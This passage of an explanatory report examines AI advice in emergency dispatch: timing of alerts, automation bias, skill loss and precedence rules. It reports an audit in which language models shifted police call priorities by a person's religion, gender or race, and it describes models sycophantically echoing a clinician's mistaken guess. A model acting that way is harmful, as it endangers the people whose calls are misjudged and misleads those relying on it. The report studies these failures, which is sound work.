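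But people who saw the advice first accepted 59 percent of the AI's poor recommendations, compared with 41 percent without timers. The average score hardly fell because the AI was right often enough to make up for these mistakes. An emergency service can't average its mistakes this way if a missed cardiac arrest matters much more than an unnecessary ambulance trip.

Swaroop and colleagues found that, among the half of participants who accepted poor advice most often, having to answer hard puzzles before seeing the advice raised scores from 55 to 70 percent. The other half got no clear benefit and were slower. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating.

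An earlier experiment with 159 people alternated periods with and without timers. People who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers were removed. Dispatchers may similarly carry habits from a busy evening into a quiet one, although nobody seems to have tested this.

Newer work suggests that delaying advice has a drawback. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5 percent of the time, so rejecting its advice was usually a mistake. In one version, the AI's answer appeared only if it contradicted the participant's own. People then rejected more of the wrong advice, but they also rejected more of the correct advice, and overall accuracy didn't improve.

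In another version, people could ask for the AI's answer, and they were more likely to follow it when they had asked. The staff in the Swedish ranking trial also had to ask for advice, and they usually followed it. But people who ask for help may already be unsure, so asking itself may not make them more receptive.

The best order may also depend on how much time people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people wrote an argumentative essay from a set of documents in either 10 or 30 minutes, according to Fu's account for the University of Chicago. With 10 minutes, those who had a language model from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone. With 30 minutes, the order seemed to reverse, but the paper describes this only as a trend. Writing an essay differs greatly from answering an emergency call, and even the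 10-minute condition lasted several times as long as a dispatcher's main decision.

### What lay volunteers can't show

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* that none of the participants in the three laboratory studies of time pressure were experts. The time limits of 10 to 60 seconds were realistic for a dispatcher, but somebody who has practised on 15 students can't have the store of patterns behind recognition-primed decisions. Experts probably form stronger first impressions than volunteers, so early AI advice may sway them less and their own hunches more. The volunteers also had all the facts on the screen from the start, while a dispatcher gets them one at a time from a frightened caller.

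*Who Goes First?* (2022) compared giving experts AI advice before and after they made an initial judgment on clinical X-rays. Mastrianni and colleagues cite it among studies in which people who had to commit to an answer first were less likely to accept AI advice, whether or not the advice was right.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts worked alone at first, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. Half of the images had a time limit. The researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted average:

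final estimate = (1 − w) × own earlier estimate + w × AI estimate

Experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own, and more when time was short. More experienced experts relied on it less. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to analyse the same experiment, reports reliance on the AI of 0.49 without a time limit and 0.55 with one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Rosbach and colleagues interpret the weight the experts gave the advice as moderate anchoring. But they also note that it is generally rational to give sound, independent advice about half the weight, and that people usually give it only about 30 percent. A weight near one half could just mean that the experts used the advice sensibly. The increase in weight under time pressure is better evidence of anchoring, but it was small.

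### The trauma experiment

Mastrianni and colleagues ran the experiment closest to dispatch, with 35 clinicians from six American health systems, including surgeons, emergency doctors and critical care doctors. Each clinician heard 12 cases based on real injured children whom a trauma team had treated. The researchers chose cases in which a statistical model's prediction of the right treatment was uncertain.

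A voice gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings. This took about 90 seconds on average, and a countdown clock allowed 30 seconds more. The clinician had to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. The researchers excluded one participant who couldn't view two of the videos, which left 34 people and 816 decisions.

Every clinician handled some cases under each of three conditions:

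1. In three cases, they had no AI support.
2. In three cases, a display collected the facts as the voice reported them and marked abnormal ones.
3. In six cases, the same display also gave a risk prediction and a recommendation for each treatment once the voice had finished.

The AI was simulated, and the researchers made a quarter of its recommendations wrong. They told participants that it could make mistakes but not how often.

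Clinicians were more likely to decide correctly with the display and recommendations together than with no support (odds ratio 1.80, 95 percent confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With the display alone, the odds ratio was 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98), so the apparent improvement could be due to chance. Decisions took about as long in all three conditions.

It is unclear whether the recommendations made the difference. The direct comparison between the displays with and without recommendations gave an odds ratio of 1.44 (0.96 to 2.14), which wasn't statistically significant either. The timing of the answers is another reason for doubt.

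### Most answers came before the recommendation

Clinicians gave about half of their first answers after the ambulance report and the first vital signs but before the main examination findings. They later changed only 89 of the 816 answers, or 11 percent.

Recommendations came too late for many of these decisions. In 103 of the 306 decisions with a correct recommendation, the clinician answered and moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. In others, the clinician saw the recommendation but kept an earlier answer. Adding up the published counts, including those for wrong recommendations, shows that clinicians gave roughly four in five of their final answers in this condition before the advice appeared.

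The early answers were already better than those without support:

| | Correct, if chosen while the case was playing | Correct, if chosen after it ended |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 56% | 55% |
| Display only | 55% | 65% |
| Display and recommendation | 64% | 68% |

The two displays were identical until the voice stopped, so the recommendations, which nobody had seen yet, can't explain the 64 percent. By rough arithmetic, early answers account for about three-quarters of the extra correct decisions in the recommendation condition.

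Chance could explain much of the gap. Easier cases could too, because these raw percentages don't adjust for difficulty. Clinicians may also have listened more carefully when they expected a recommendation to check their answer against. That would be a benefit, but a different one from good advice correcting a bad decision.

After a correct recommendation appeared, 15 answers switched from wrong to right and, according to the article, 15 switched to wrong, so switching would have produced no net gain.

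The second figure looks odd. It means that clinicians switched to a wrong answer in 15 of the 103 cases where the AI had just supported their right one. When a wrong recommendation contradicted a right answer, they switched in only 2 of 31 cases. The article's breakdown also covers only 66 of the 69 wrong answers. It lists 29 clinicians whose first answer came after a correct recommendation and was right, but has no entry for those whose first answer at that point was wrong. Some of the 15 may be first answers that were put in the wrong category.

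Even if only three answers changed from right to wrong, the net gain would be 12 of 306 decisions, or about 4 percentage points. Clinicians corrected 15 of the 66 wrong answers that were followed by a correct recommendation and kept the other 51. That 23 percent correction rate is close to the quarter of misses that alerts may have prevented in Copenhagen. Both estimates are imprecise, but in both studies most people who had already reached a wrong decision kept it.

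Mastrianni and colleagues found no effect of a recommendation's correctness on the accuracy of clinicians' decisions. If clinicians had relied heavily on the recommendations, wrong ones should have made their decisions noticeably worse.

The participants' comments are consistent with this. Eighteen said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. One emergency doctor found a conflicting recommendation useful even when it was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". A surgical resident worried that "we quickly start to anchor on the AI unconsciously". Some also feared legal trouble if they ignored the AI.

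The study's relevance to dispatch is limited because the clinicians worked alone, online, on recorded cases, and could see a monitor with vital signs, which a dispatcher never has. But they heard the facts one at a time and had to act before they were sure, so the experiment probably resembles an emergency call more than the alien puzzles do.

### Early advice or late advice

Early advice can fix the dispatcher's judgement before the important facts are known. The AI also has fewer facts at that point, so its advice is most likely to be wrong when it has the most influence. Later advice draws on more of the call, but the dispatcher may have already decided by then. Even the Copenhagen alerts, which came before dispatchers recognised the cardiac arrest, may have appeared after many of them had formed a view.

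The harm a mistake would do can help determine when to give advice. For cardiac arrest, advice should probably come as soon as it is reasonably reliable. If dispatchers had to commit to an answer first, and this took 14 seconds as it did in the alien experiment, survival would fall by about half a percentage point according to the King County formula. Anchoring on a false alarm usually leads only to extra questions or unnecessary chest compressions.

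When the software rates a call as less urgent than it sounds, the dispatcher should choose a priority first, and the software should show its lower one only afterwards, if at all. An early "low risk" could lead the dispatcher to hear everything the caller says next as reassuring, and the patient could die waiting.

Wording may matter as well. "Possible cardiac arrest" gives the dispatcher a conclusion to anchor on, while "Ask how long the gaps between breaths are" prompts them to get a new fact. But questions can also narrow attention, which seems to be why the Norwegian nurses became worse at getting the patient's location when they used suggested questions. Labelling advice as uncertain helped the volunteers predicting students' results, but the Swedish staff followed confident and unconfident advice about equally often.

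A dispatch centre could test the effect of timing by repeating the Copenhagen trial with a third group, in which the alert would appear only after the dispatcher had entered an answer about breathing. The analysis should include false alerts, since they would show whether early advice leads dispatchers to wrong decisions as well as faster right ones.

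## Overtrust: following wrong advice

Dispatchers who act on a false alert may have anchored on it because it came first. They may also trust the software more than its accuracy warrants, regardless of when in the call the alert appears. This overtrust stems from automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of checking for oneself. Automation bias leads to commission errors, in which people act on wrong output, for example by giving CPR instructions for a patient who has fainted. It also leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

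Psychologists first described automation bias in aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students flew a simple simulated aircraft, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and some without. Students with the computer responded correctly to 59 percent of the events it failed to report, compared with 97 percent for students without it. Students also followed wrong instructions from the computer when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. In a related simulator study of airline pilots, a false fire warning led pilots to shut down a healthy engine, and many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. A dispatcher who accepts a false cardiac arrest alert might likewise sincerely remember gasping that never occurred, so a reviewer should listen to the recording.

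Neither study compared hurried people with unhurried ones, so they show that automation bias exists but not that time pressure causes it.

### When the screen stays quiet

Suppose the wife in the kitchen says "sort of snoring", the dispatcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance of cardiac arrest, and no alert appears. The Copenhagen model gave no alert on 15 percent of the arrests it processed and on 97.4 percent of other calls, so the lack of an alert should multiply the odds of arrest by 0.15 / 0.974, or about 0.15. This lowers the chance of arrest from 50 to 13 percent, which is still high enough to justify asking about the gaps between breaths. A dispatcher who moves on to another diagnosis instead has made an omission error.

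Even 13 percent is probably too low. The calculation assumes that the model's misses are unrelated to the dispatcher's doubts, but many of the misses were on calls that also mislead people. The lack of an alert is therefore least informative on the calls where dispatchers most want help.

Outages make the problem worse. The Copenhagen software failed to process a quarter of the calls, and counting those, it raised no alert for about 36 percent of all arrests. If the screen looks the same when the software is down as when it finds nothing, the lack of an alert should lower a dispatcher's estimate of the chance of cardiac arrest only from 50 to 27 percent. No dispatcher can work this out during a call. A small light showing whether the software is processing the call would solve part of the problem and take no time to use.

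Missing a cardiac arrest does more harm than a false alarm, because a dispatcher who takes the lack of an alert as reassurance may leave the patient without CPR until the ambulance arrives. False alarms get more attention because people can count them.

The Copenhagen trial couldn't detect omission errors because it randomised only calls that the model had flagged. If dispatchers had become less watchful on the other calls, comparing the two groups would not have revealed it. Dispatchers recognised 77.5 percent of arrests during the live period and 72.5 percent in the 2014 recordings, which is mildly reassuring, though other things at the centre may have changed in between.

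### Does time pressure make overtrust worse?

The argument that it does has four steps:

1. Checking advice takes time or attention.
2. People in a hurry therefore check less.
3. People who don't check follow the advice instead of ignoring it.
4. Some of the extra advice they follow is wrong, and they would have caught it with more time.

The first two steps are hard to dispute for a dispatcher who is talking, typing and listening at once. The third is much less certain, because ignoring the screen also saves time. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which people relied more on automation under time limits and a 2022 study in which they relied on it less. The volunteers treating sick aliens accepted more poor advice when they could see timers. This is the clearest support for the whole argument, but the volunteers had only just learned the task, which was invented.

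The best test with professionals is the pathology experiment that Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues first analysed for automation bias in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024). The time limit was a ten-second countdown. The researchers treated an expert's estimate of the share of tumour cells as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum for a common DNA test. They then counted the cases in which an expert was right alone but wrong after receiving wrong advice from the AI.

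Of the 560 estimates made with AI, 38 were such reversals, or about 7 percent. Nineteen happened with the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure did not make them more frequent. But the experts gave the AI's estimates slightly more weight when hurried.

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the reversals more severe, based on wrong estimates that were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. The evidence is weak because each group had 19 cases and errors varied by about 20 points from case to case, so chance could easily produce a gap of 8 points.

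The 7 percent could also be too high or too low. No group repeated the task without AI, so some experts may have crossed the 25 percent line only because their estimates vary between attempts. But the 560 estimates include many where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher. The AI brought the average estimate closer to the truth, but it corrected only 29 wrong answers, fewer than the number of right answers it overturned. It was trained on one set of images and was accurate on about half of the images in the experiment.

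More time doesn't guarantee more checking. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more to lose took longer to decide but, if anything, deferred more often to an AI that was wrong. Extra time alone barely helped the volunteers predicting students' results. Trauma clinicians under time pressure, however, rarely abandoned a correct answer after a wrong recommendation.

The evidence that time pressure worsens overtrust is thin and mixed. People seem to rely on advice somewhat more when rushed, but no one has shown that time pressure makes professionals more likely to abandon a correct decision for wrong advice, and no one has tested this with dispatchers.

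### Doctors with time to think

Doctors also follow wrong advice when they aren't particularly rushed. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

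Doctors with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Both groups had the same time limit, which averaged more than twelve minutes per case, so the trial did not measure the effect of time pressure.

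Some of the 14-point difference may not be due to overtrust. Doctors given flawed recommendations received bad advice on three cases where the other group received good advice, and the trial had no group working without AI. If doctors would have scored 75 percent on their own, the bad advice did little harm and the good advice helped a lot. Trials of this kind need a third group without AI to separate the two effects.

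An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, compared how each radiologist did with correct and with wrong advice. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The share fell less for very experienced radiologists, from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

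In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a study by Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. When the AI was wrong, its explanations reduced laypeople's accuracy by about 21 percent, but physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students followed wrong advice more often than experienced doctors did.

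The timing of the AI's advice may help explain the disagreement. Physicians in the Columbia study deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own view, and the radiologists could see the suggestion as they read. The radiologists had also just seen the system get ten cases in a row right.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice doesn't eliminate overtrust. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw a language model's answer and its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent over 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong.

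The counts fit the formula for the gain from advice. The model was right and the physician wrong in 23 percent of decisions (A), and physicians then switched 64 percent of the time (F). The model was wrong and the physician right in 6.5 percent (B), and physicians then gave up their right answer 35 percent of the time (G). Switches to the right answer added 14.9 percentage points to accuracy, and switches to the wrong answer subtracted 2.3. At these switching rates, advice would lower overall accuracy only if cases where only the physician was right were nearly twice as common as cases where only the model was right. Average accuracy can therefore rise even when people abandon about a third of their right answers after wrong advice.

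When physicians thought a cited source supported the model's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. Chanda and colleagues didn't randomise the citations, and physicians already leaning towards the model's answer may be quicker to see support for it in a source. Still, citations seem to make people less cautious, and a dispatcher doesn't have time to check them properly.

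*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether feedback reduces overtrust over time. In the study, 105 doctors each decided whether to give a new drug to 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients "highly sensitive" to the drug and half "lowly sensitive". The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. The doctors learned each patient's outcome immediately.

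The doctors gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the right answer for both was 50. The labels had led them to treat more of the first group, and the higher number of recoveries in that group then seemed to confirm the labels. A typical doctor would have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30.

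Something similar could happen in a dispatch centre. If software rates a call as low priority and the dispatcher sends a slow ambulance, nobody may learn whether a faster one would have helped the patient, so the rating will seem right.

Some overtrust in AI comes from a tendency to trust advice from any source. According to *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Gaube and colleagues found that wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a radiologist. A wrong remark from a respected colleague might mislead a dispatcher just as easily, but a colleague does not comment on every call in the building, as an AI system could.

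### How a model's bias could reach the dispatcher's decision

Overtrust matters more when a model's errors affect some groups of people more than others. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) tested eleven language models on 15 invented emergency calls. Each call had two versions that differed in one detail about a person. In five calls, one version gave somebody Islamic dress or a Muslim name and the other didn't. Another five swapped a woman for a man. In the last five, the caller either described a suspect as a Black man or did not mention race.

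The models had to assign each call a priority from the police version of MPDS, which runs from OMEGA, for a report taken by telephone, to ECHO. Guey and colleagues merged CHARLIE into BRAVO, leaving five levels, and prompted the models to judge only what had happened and whether there was immediate danger. Each model answered each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,800 answers.

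The average change in priority, ignoring its direction, was 0.193 levels for religious appearance, 0.117 for gender and 0.082 for race. Nearly all of the change came from the nine ambiguous calls, about things like loitering or an abandoned bag, where the average was 0.207. In the six calls about violence in progress, such as a stabbing in a park, it was 0.015.

The direction depended on the story. These are the average changes across all eleven models, with a plus sign for a higher priority:

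| Call | Detail that changed | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man leaves a backpack at a subway station | Muslim appearance or name | +0.39 | +0.23 |
| Man with a backpack stands near a monument | Muslim appearance or name | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| Stranger follows the caller home at night | Caller is a woman, not a man | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Stranger follows the caller home at night | Stranger described as a Black man | −0.22 | −0.11 |
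| Drunk man is aggressive outside a bar | Man described as Black | +0.12 | +0.06 |

The two Mandarin figures for race could be chance. A few models produced most of the drop in priority for the monument call. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered it by 1.7 levels in English and 2 levels in Mandarin. Across all the calls, DeepSeek V3.2 changed its answers most (0.269 levels on average) and Llama 4 Maverick least (0.033). Gender made about twice as much difference in Mandarin as in English, and race about half as much, so a centre that tests a model in one language can't assume the result holds in another.

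Who is harmed depends on the call. A higher priority for the backpack call sends armed officers faster towards a man because he looks Muslim. A lower priority for the caller being followed makes that caller wait longer, seemingly because the models overcorrect for a stereotype. Guey and colleagues can't tell which of the two versions got the right priority, and they tested no human dispatchers. They cite research in which human dispatchers show the opposite racial bias, so a dispatcher who overtrusts one of these models might replace one bias with another.

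In the English result, describing the stranger as Black lowered the priority by 0.22 levels, which is equivalent to about one such call in five dropping by one level. If dispatchers adopted the lower priority half of the time, about one such call in nine would get a slower response because of the racial description.

Dispatchers are also badly placed to catch this bias. Guey and colleagues cite earlier research on 515,155 police calls, in which dispatchers classified 93 percent of in-progress incidents correctly but only 83 percent of the others. The model's bias is strongest on these other calls. A single ALPHA answer wouldn't look wrong either, since it is reasonable for many ambiguous calls. The bias shows only when somebody compares the two versions of a call. A centre could do that before buying a model, by changing one detail at a time in its old transcripts, without affecting live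 calls.

### What the remedies cost in seconds

Keeping a person in charge doesn't solve the problem by itself. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people aren't always effective or consistent reviewers of what AI produces. The usual proposals for improving their review take up very different amounts of the call. The 14 seconds below comes from the experiment with the aliens, and the other times are rough estimates.

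| Remedy | Extra time during the call | Work outside the call |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher judges before seeing the advice | About 14 seconds as a separate step, close to none if it uses an answer they already have to enter | Changes to the software |
| Screen shows how confident the model is | About 1 second for a colour | Checking the ratings against real outcomes |
| Screen gives reasons | About 5 seconds for 20 words | Checking that the reasons are true |
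| Training on the system's known failures | None | A few hours per dispatcher |
| Practice without the system | None | Perhaps a dozen mock calls a year |

The Columbia result supports having people make their own judgment before they see the AI's advice, though Mastrianni and colleagues point out that methods that make people think first generally slow them down. A dispatcher has to enter whether the patient is awake and breathing normally in any case, so the software could hold back reassuring advice until both answers are in and add almost no time to the call.

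The dispatcher's first judgement should also stay out of the model's input. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models* warns that a clinician's preliminary diagnosis can steer a language model towards the same mistake, and the model's confident answer then seems to confirm it. A dispatch nurse might type "drunk?" into the notes, the model might then rate the call as minor, and the nurse would take that as a second opinion. A model that works only from the caller's words would avoid this, but it would miss whatever else the notes contain.

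**Showing confidence.** Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a form of confidence display in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three language models from different families. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the other doctors' (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

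The gain is useful, and checking a coloured light takes only a glance, but the trial can't show whether the light or the accuracy figure produced it. The Swedish ambulance staff took little notice of their coloured marks, but those came from the same model that gave the advice, whereas Qazi and colleagues checked the advice with other models. A separate model may be better at spotting errors than the one that made them. This check fails when all the models make the same mistake, which is likely if the caller has wrongly said that the patient is breathing normally.

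**Giving reasons** seems to be the remedy most likely to backfire. The supporting citations in the dermatology study were associated with more deference to wrong answers, and the fluent explanations in the Columbia study misled laypeople. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), misleading explanations lowered the accuracy of 111 medical students, and correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Many dispatchers have no medical training, so they may react more like the students than like experienced physicians.

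If reading an explanation delayed CPR by five seconds, it would also lower an arrest patient's chance of survival by about 0.2 percentage points under the King County formula. A single word from the call may explain an alert better than a sentence. If the alert shows that it was triggered by "snoring", a dispatcher who heard the caller say "scoring" or "ignoring" can reject it at once.

General training seems to be a weak defence, since the doctors who took a 20-hour course still did worse with flawed advice. Warning people about errors may help more. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 175 students classified tissue samples with an AI's help. One group was told that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time, another that it was right 80 percent of the time, and a third was told nothing about its accuracy. The first two statements are equivalent, but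 the paper concludes that a warning about error reduces the bias people pick up from the AI.

A dispatch centre can tell its dispatchers something more specific than "20 percent wrong". Copenhagen's researchers know which arrests their model misses, so trainers could play recordings of those calls and teach dispatchers to give little weight to the absence of an alert when there is a language barrier. The training shouldn't consist only of failures, because dispatchers who hear only the model's worst calls may start ignoring its alerts. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found ten that described problems such as over-reliance. In others, clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after seeing errors even though the system was performing as expected.

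### Practice without the system, and loss of skill

The best-known evidence that AI can erode a skill comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before it was introduced and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients after they had got used to working with it.

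A fall of six points in a few months is large. The study included only 19 doctors, and because it was observational, the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. But the doctors were experienced, and people used to seeing a box around a growth may plausibly search less actively when no box appears.

Nobody seems to have measured this in dispatchers. They may be more vulnerable than endoscopists because they get so little practice. A dispatcher who takes 30 cardiac arrest calls a year, with software that flags 85 percent of them, has four or five left to recognise without help, and those will tend to be the hardest. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that automation in industrial control rooms takes over the routine cases and leaves operators with the difficult ones and less practice. Working without the software is also an ordinary event, as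 Copenhagen's outages show.

Mock calls with the advice software switched off are the obvious way to maintain the skill. They could follow the sessions that Meischke and colleagues planned, and simulating the caller with software could make them cheaper.

A centre could measure each year how well its dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests on their own by hiding a random tenth of its alerts. Copenhagen's model flagged about 700 real arrests a year, so this would hide about 70. If the trial's gain of 2.6 percentage points was real, dispatchers would miss about two more arrests a year. If recognising an arrest that would otherwise be missed saves one patient in 40, roughly one more patient would die every twenty years. Hiding alerts would be hard to justify if they were known to help much more than that, and some centres may reasonably refuse to hide any correct alert. They could still log what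 each dispatcher had entered before the alert appeared, which gives a cruder measure at no risk to patients.

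## Which should prevail when protocol, AI and dispatcher disagree

Logging what dispatchers enter before an alert appears would also show a centre how often the protocol, the AI and the dispatcher disagree. The centre needs a precedence rule, fixed in advance, that settles which source prevails, because there is no time to debate this while a patient isn't breathing. MPDS already has such a rule for the protocol and the dispatcher. Where the agency allows overrides, the dispatcher may raise the code but not lower it. AI adds a third source, and most of the difficulty comes from calls where it disagrees with both the protocol and the dispatcher.

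### Eight combinations

Suppose the protocol, the AI and the dispatcher can each rate a call only as critical, meaning that it needs the highest priority, or as not critical. That gives eight combinations. The protocol's rating is the code that the dispatcher's entries produce, which can differ from the dispatcher's own opinion, as it does for the Oslo nurses who send ambulances they think nobody needs.

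| Protocol | AI | Dispatcher | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Critical | Critical | Send the full response and start any instructions |
| Critical | Critical | Not critical | Send the full response; the dispatcher notes the doubt and keeps asking |
| Critical | Not critical | Critical | Send the full response; the missing alert changes nothing |
| Critical | Not critical | Not critical | Send the full response; a second person may downgrade it afterwards |
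| Not critical | Critical | Critical | The dispatcher raises the call at once |
| Not critical | Critical | Not critical | The dispatcher asks one fixed question, and raises the call unless the answer is reassuring |
| Not critical | Not critical | Critical | The dispatcher raises the call and records why |
| Not critical | Not critical | Not critical | Send the ordinary response and tell the caller when to ring back |

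The protocol, the AI and the dispatcher can all agree that a call is not critical and still be wrong, because all three depend on the same caller. If a wife mistakenly insists that her husband is breathing fine, all three assessments rest on that error. The only safeguard left then is to tell her when to call back, which takes a few seconds.

When only the protocol rates a call as critical, the dispatcher is often right to doubt the rating, since many urgent dispatches turn out to be unnecessary. But the lack of an AI alert adds little support for that doubt and may be part of what caused it. Once the ambulance is on its way, a supervisor or the doctor on call can review the case and cancel the ambulance if they agree that the call isn't critical.

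When only the dispatcher rates the call as critical, the argument for letting them raise its priority is that a mistake would do little harm. The London study of overrides was too small to show whether such hunches are accurate. Requiring dispatchers to record their reasons would let the centre find out.

The remaining hard case is a call that only the AI rates as critical. Alerts are meant for these calls, but most of the alerts on them are false.

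### Four precedence rules

A centre could adopt any of these:

1. The dispatcher decides freely, and the protocol and the AI only advise.
2. Any source can raise the priority, and none can lower it alone.
3. The protocol decides, but an AI alert triggers a fixed extra step in it, such as one more question about breathing.
4. The device decides, and the dispatcher carries out the decision.

They differ most when one source stands against the other two:

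| Rule | Only the AI rates the call critical | Only the dispatcher does | Only the protocol does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher decides | Not critical | Critical | Not critical |
| Raise only | Critical | Critical | Critical |
| Fixed extra step | One more question | Critical, if the agency allows overrides | Critical |
| Device decides | Critical | Not critical | Not critical |

Both randomised trials left dispatchers free to reject the advice, and in both the staff captured only part of the possible gain. The advantage of free choice is that dispatchers can use information that neither the script nor the model takes into account. But in a centre that runs MPDS, a dispatcher who may not lower a code from the script could, oddly, dismiss any alert without giving a reason.

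The raise-only rule gives the AI the same power MPDS already gives dispatchers, to raise a call's priority but not lower it. It protects against the worst kind of error, which is lowering a dying patient's priority and sending a slow ambulance. It would also stop a biased model from lowering anybody's priority, although the model could still raise some groups' calls more readily than others'. The rule is much less attractive for police calls, where a higher priority isn't always safer. Sending armed officers faster can endanger a man who has only put down a backpack.

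A less obvious weakness of the rule is that each added source can only add alarms. Copenhagen's model wrongly flags 2.6 percent of ordinary calls. If a centre ran five such models, for cardiac arrest, stroke, sepsis and so on, and their errors were unrelated, together they would wrongly flag about 12 percent of ordinary calls, or about 16,000 calls a year at Copenhagen's volume of 130,000 emergency calls. A centre that adopts the rule for one alert therefore needs to limit the total number of extra dispatches all its alerts may cause.

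With a fixed extra step, the alert triggers a scripted question, which the dispatcher must ask whether or not they believe the alert. The question could be "Tell me every time he takes a breath", since counting breaths aloud improved recognition in one American study. A scripted question also suits people under stress. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated heart emergency in which stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist actions, but their communication, recall of the case and overall performance got worse. A stressed dispatcher will probably manage to read out a practised question, but may not manage to weigh up a probability.

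### The defibrillator

Letting the device decide is settled practice in at least two places. One is the automated external defibrillator (AED), which reads the heart's rhythm through two pads on the patient's chest and works out whether a shock could help. With most models, a person must then press a button to deliver the shock. A bystander can withhold a shock that the AED advises, but can't give one that it doesn't advise. This is the reverse of the raise-only rule, since a shock requires the device and the person to agree. Requiring agreement makes sense because a shock can stop a heart that is beating normally.

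AEDs are very accurate at deciding whether to shock. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* examined 3,144 AED decisions during the resuscitation of 285 patients. Sensitivity for rhythms that a shock can correct was 94.9 percent. Specificity was 100 percent for a normal rhythm, 99.7 percent for a flat line and 99.3 percent for other rhythms. The patients weren't a random sample, since all of them had started with a rhythm that the AED judged shockable, but most of the later readings were hard because they were taken during chest compressions.

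Children's heart rhythms are harder to classify. *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of children in cardiac arrest, compared the device's decisions with experts' labels on 1,600 segments of heart tracing. The device missed 9 of the 85 shockable rhythms and wrongly advised a shock for 3 of the 1,515 others. Of its 79 decisions to shock, 76 (96 percent) were right.

The AED succeeds partly because people attach it only to patients who seem unresponsive. Shockable rhythms therefore made up about 5 percent of its readings, whereas arrests make up less than 1 percent of emergency calls. But its advice to shock also multiplies the odds of a shockable rhythm by about 450, while the Copenhagen alert multiplies the odds of an arrest by 33. Even at Copenhagen's rate of one true case in 152, three-quarters of the AED's decisions to shock would be right, compared with 18 percent of Copenhagen's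 alerts.

The harm from a missed shockable rhythm is also limited, because the rescuer goes back to chest compressions and the AED checks again about two minutes later. The American Heart Association published minimum sensitivities and specificities for AEDs in 1997, and standards bodies adopted them, according to *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs*. AI for emergency dispatch doesn't seem to have an equivalent standard.

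### Überlingen

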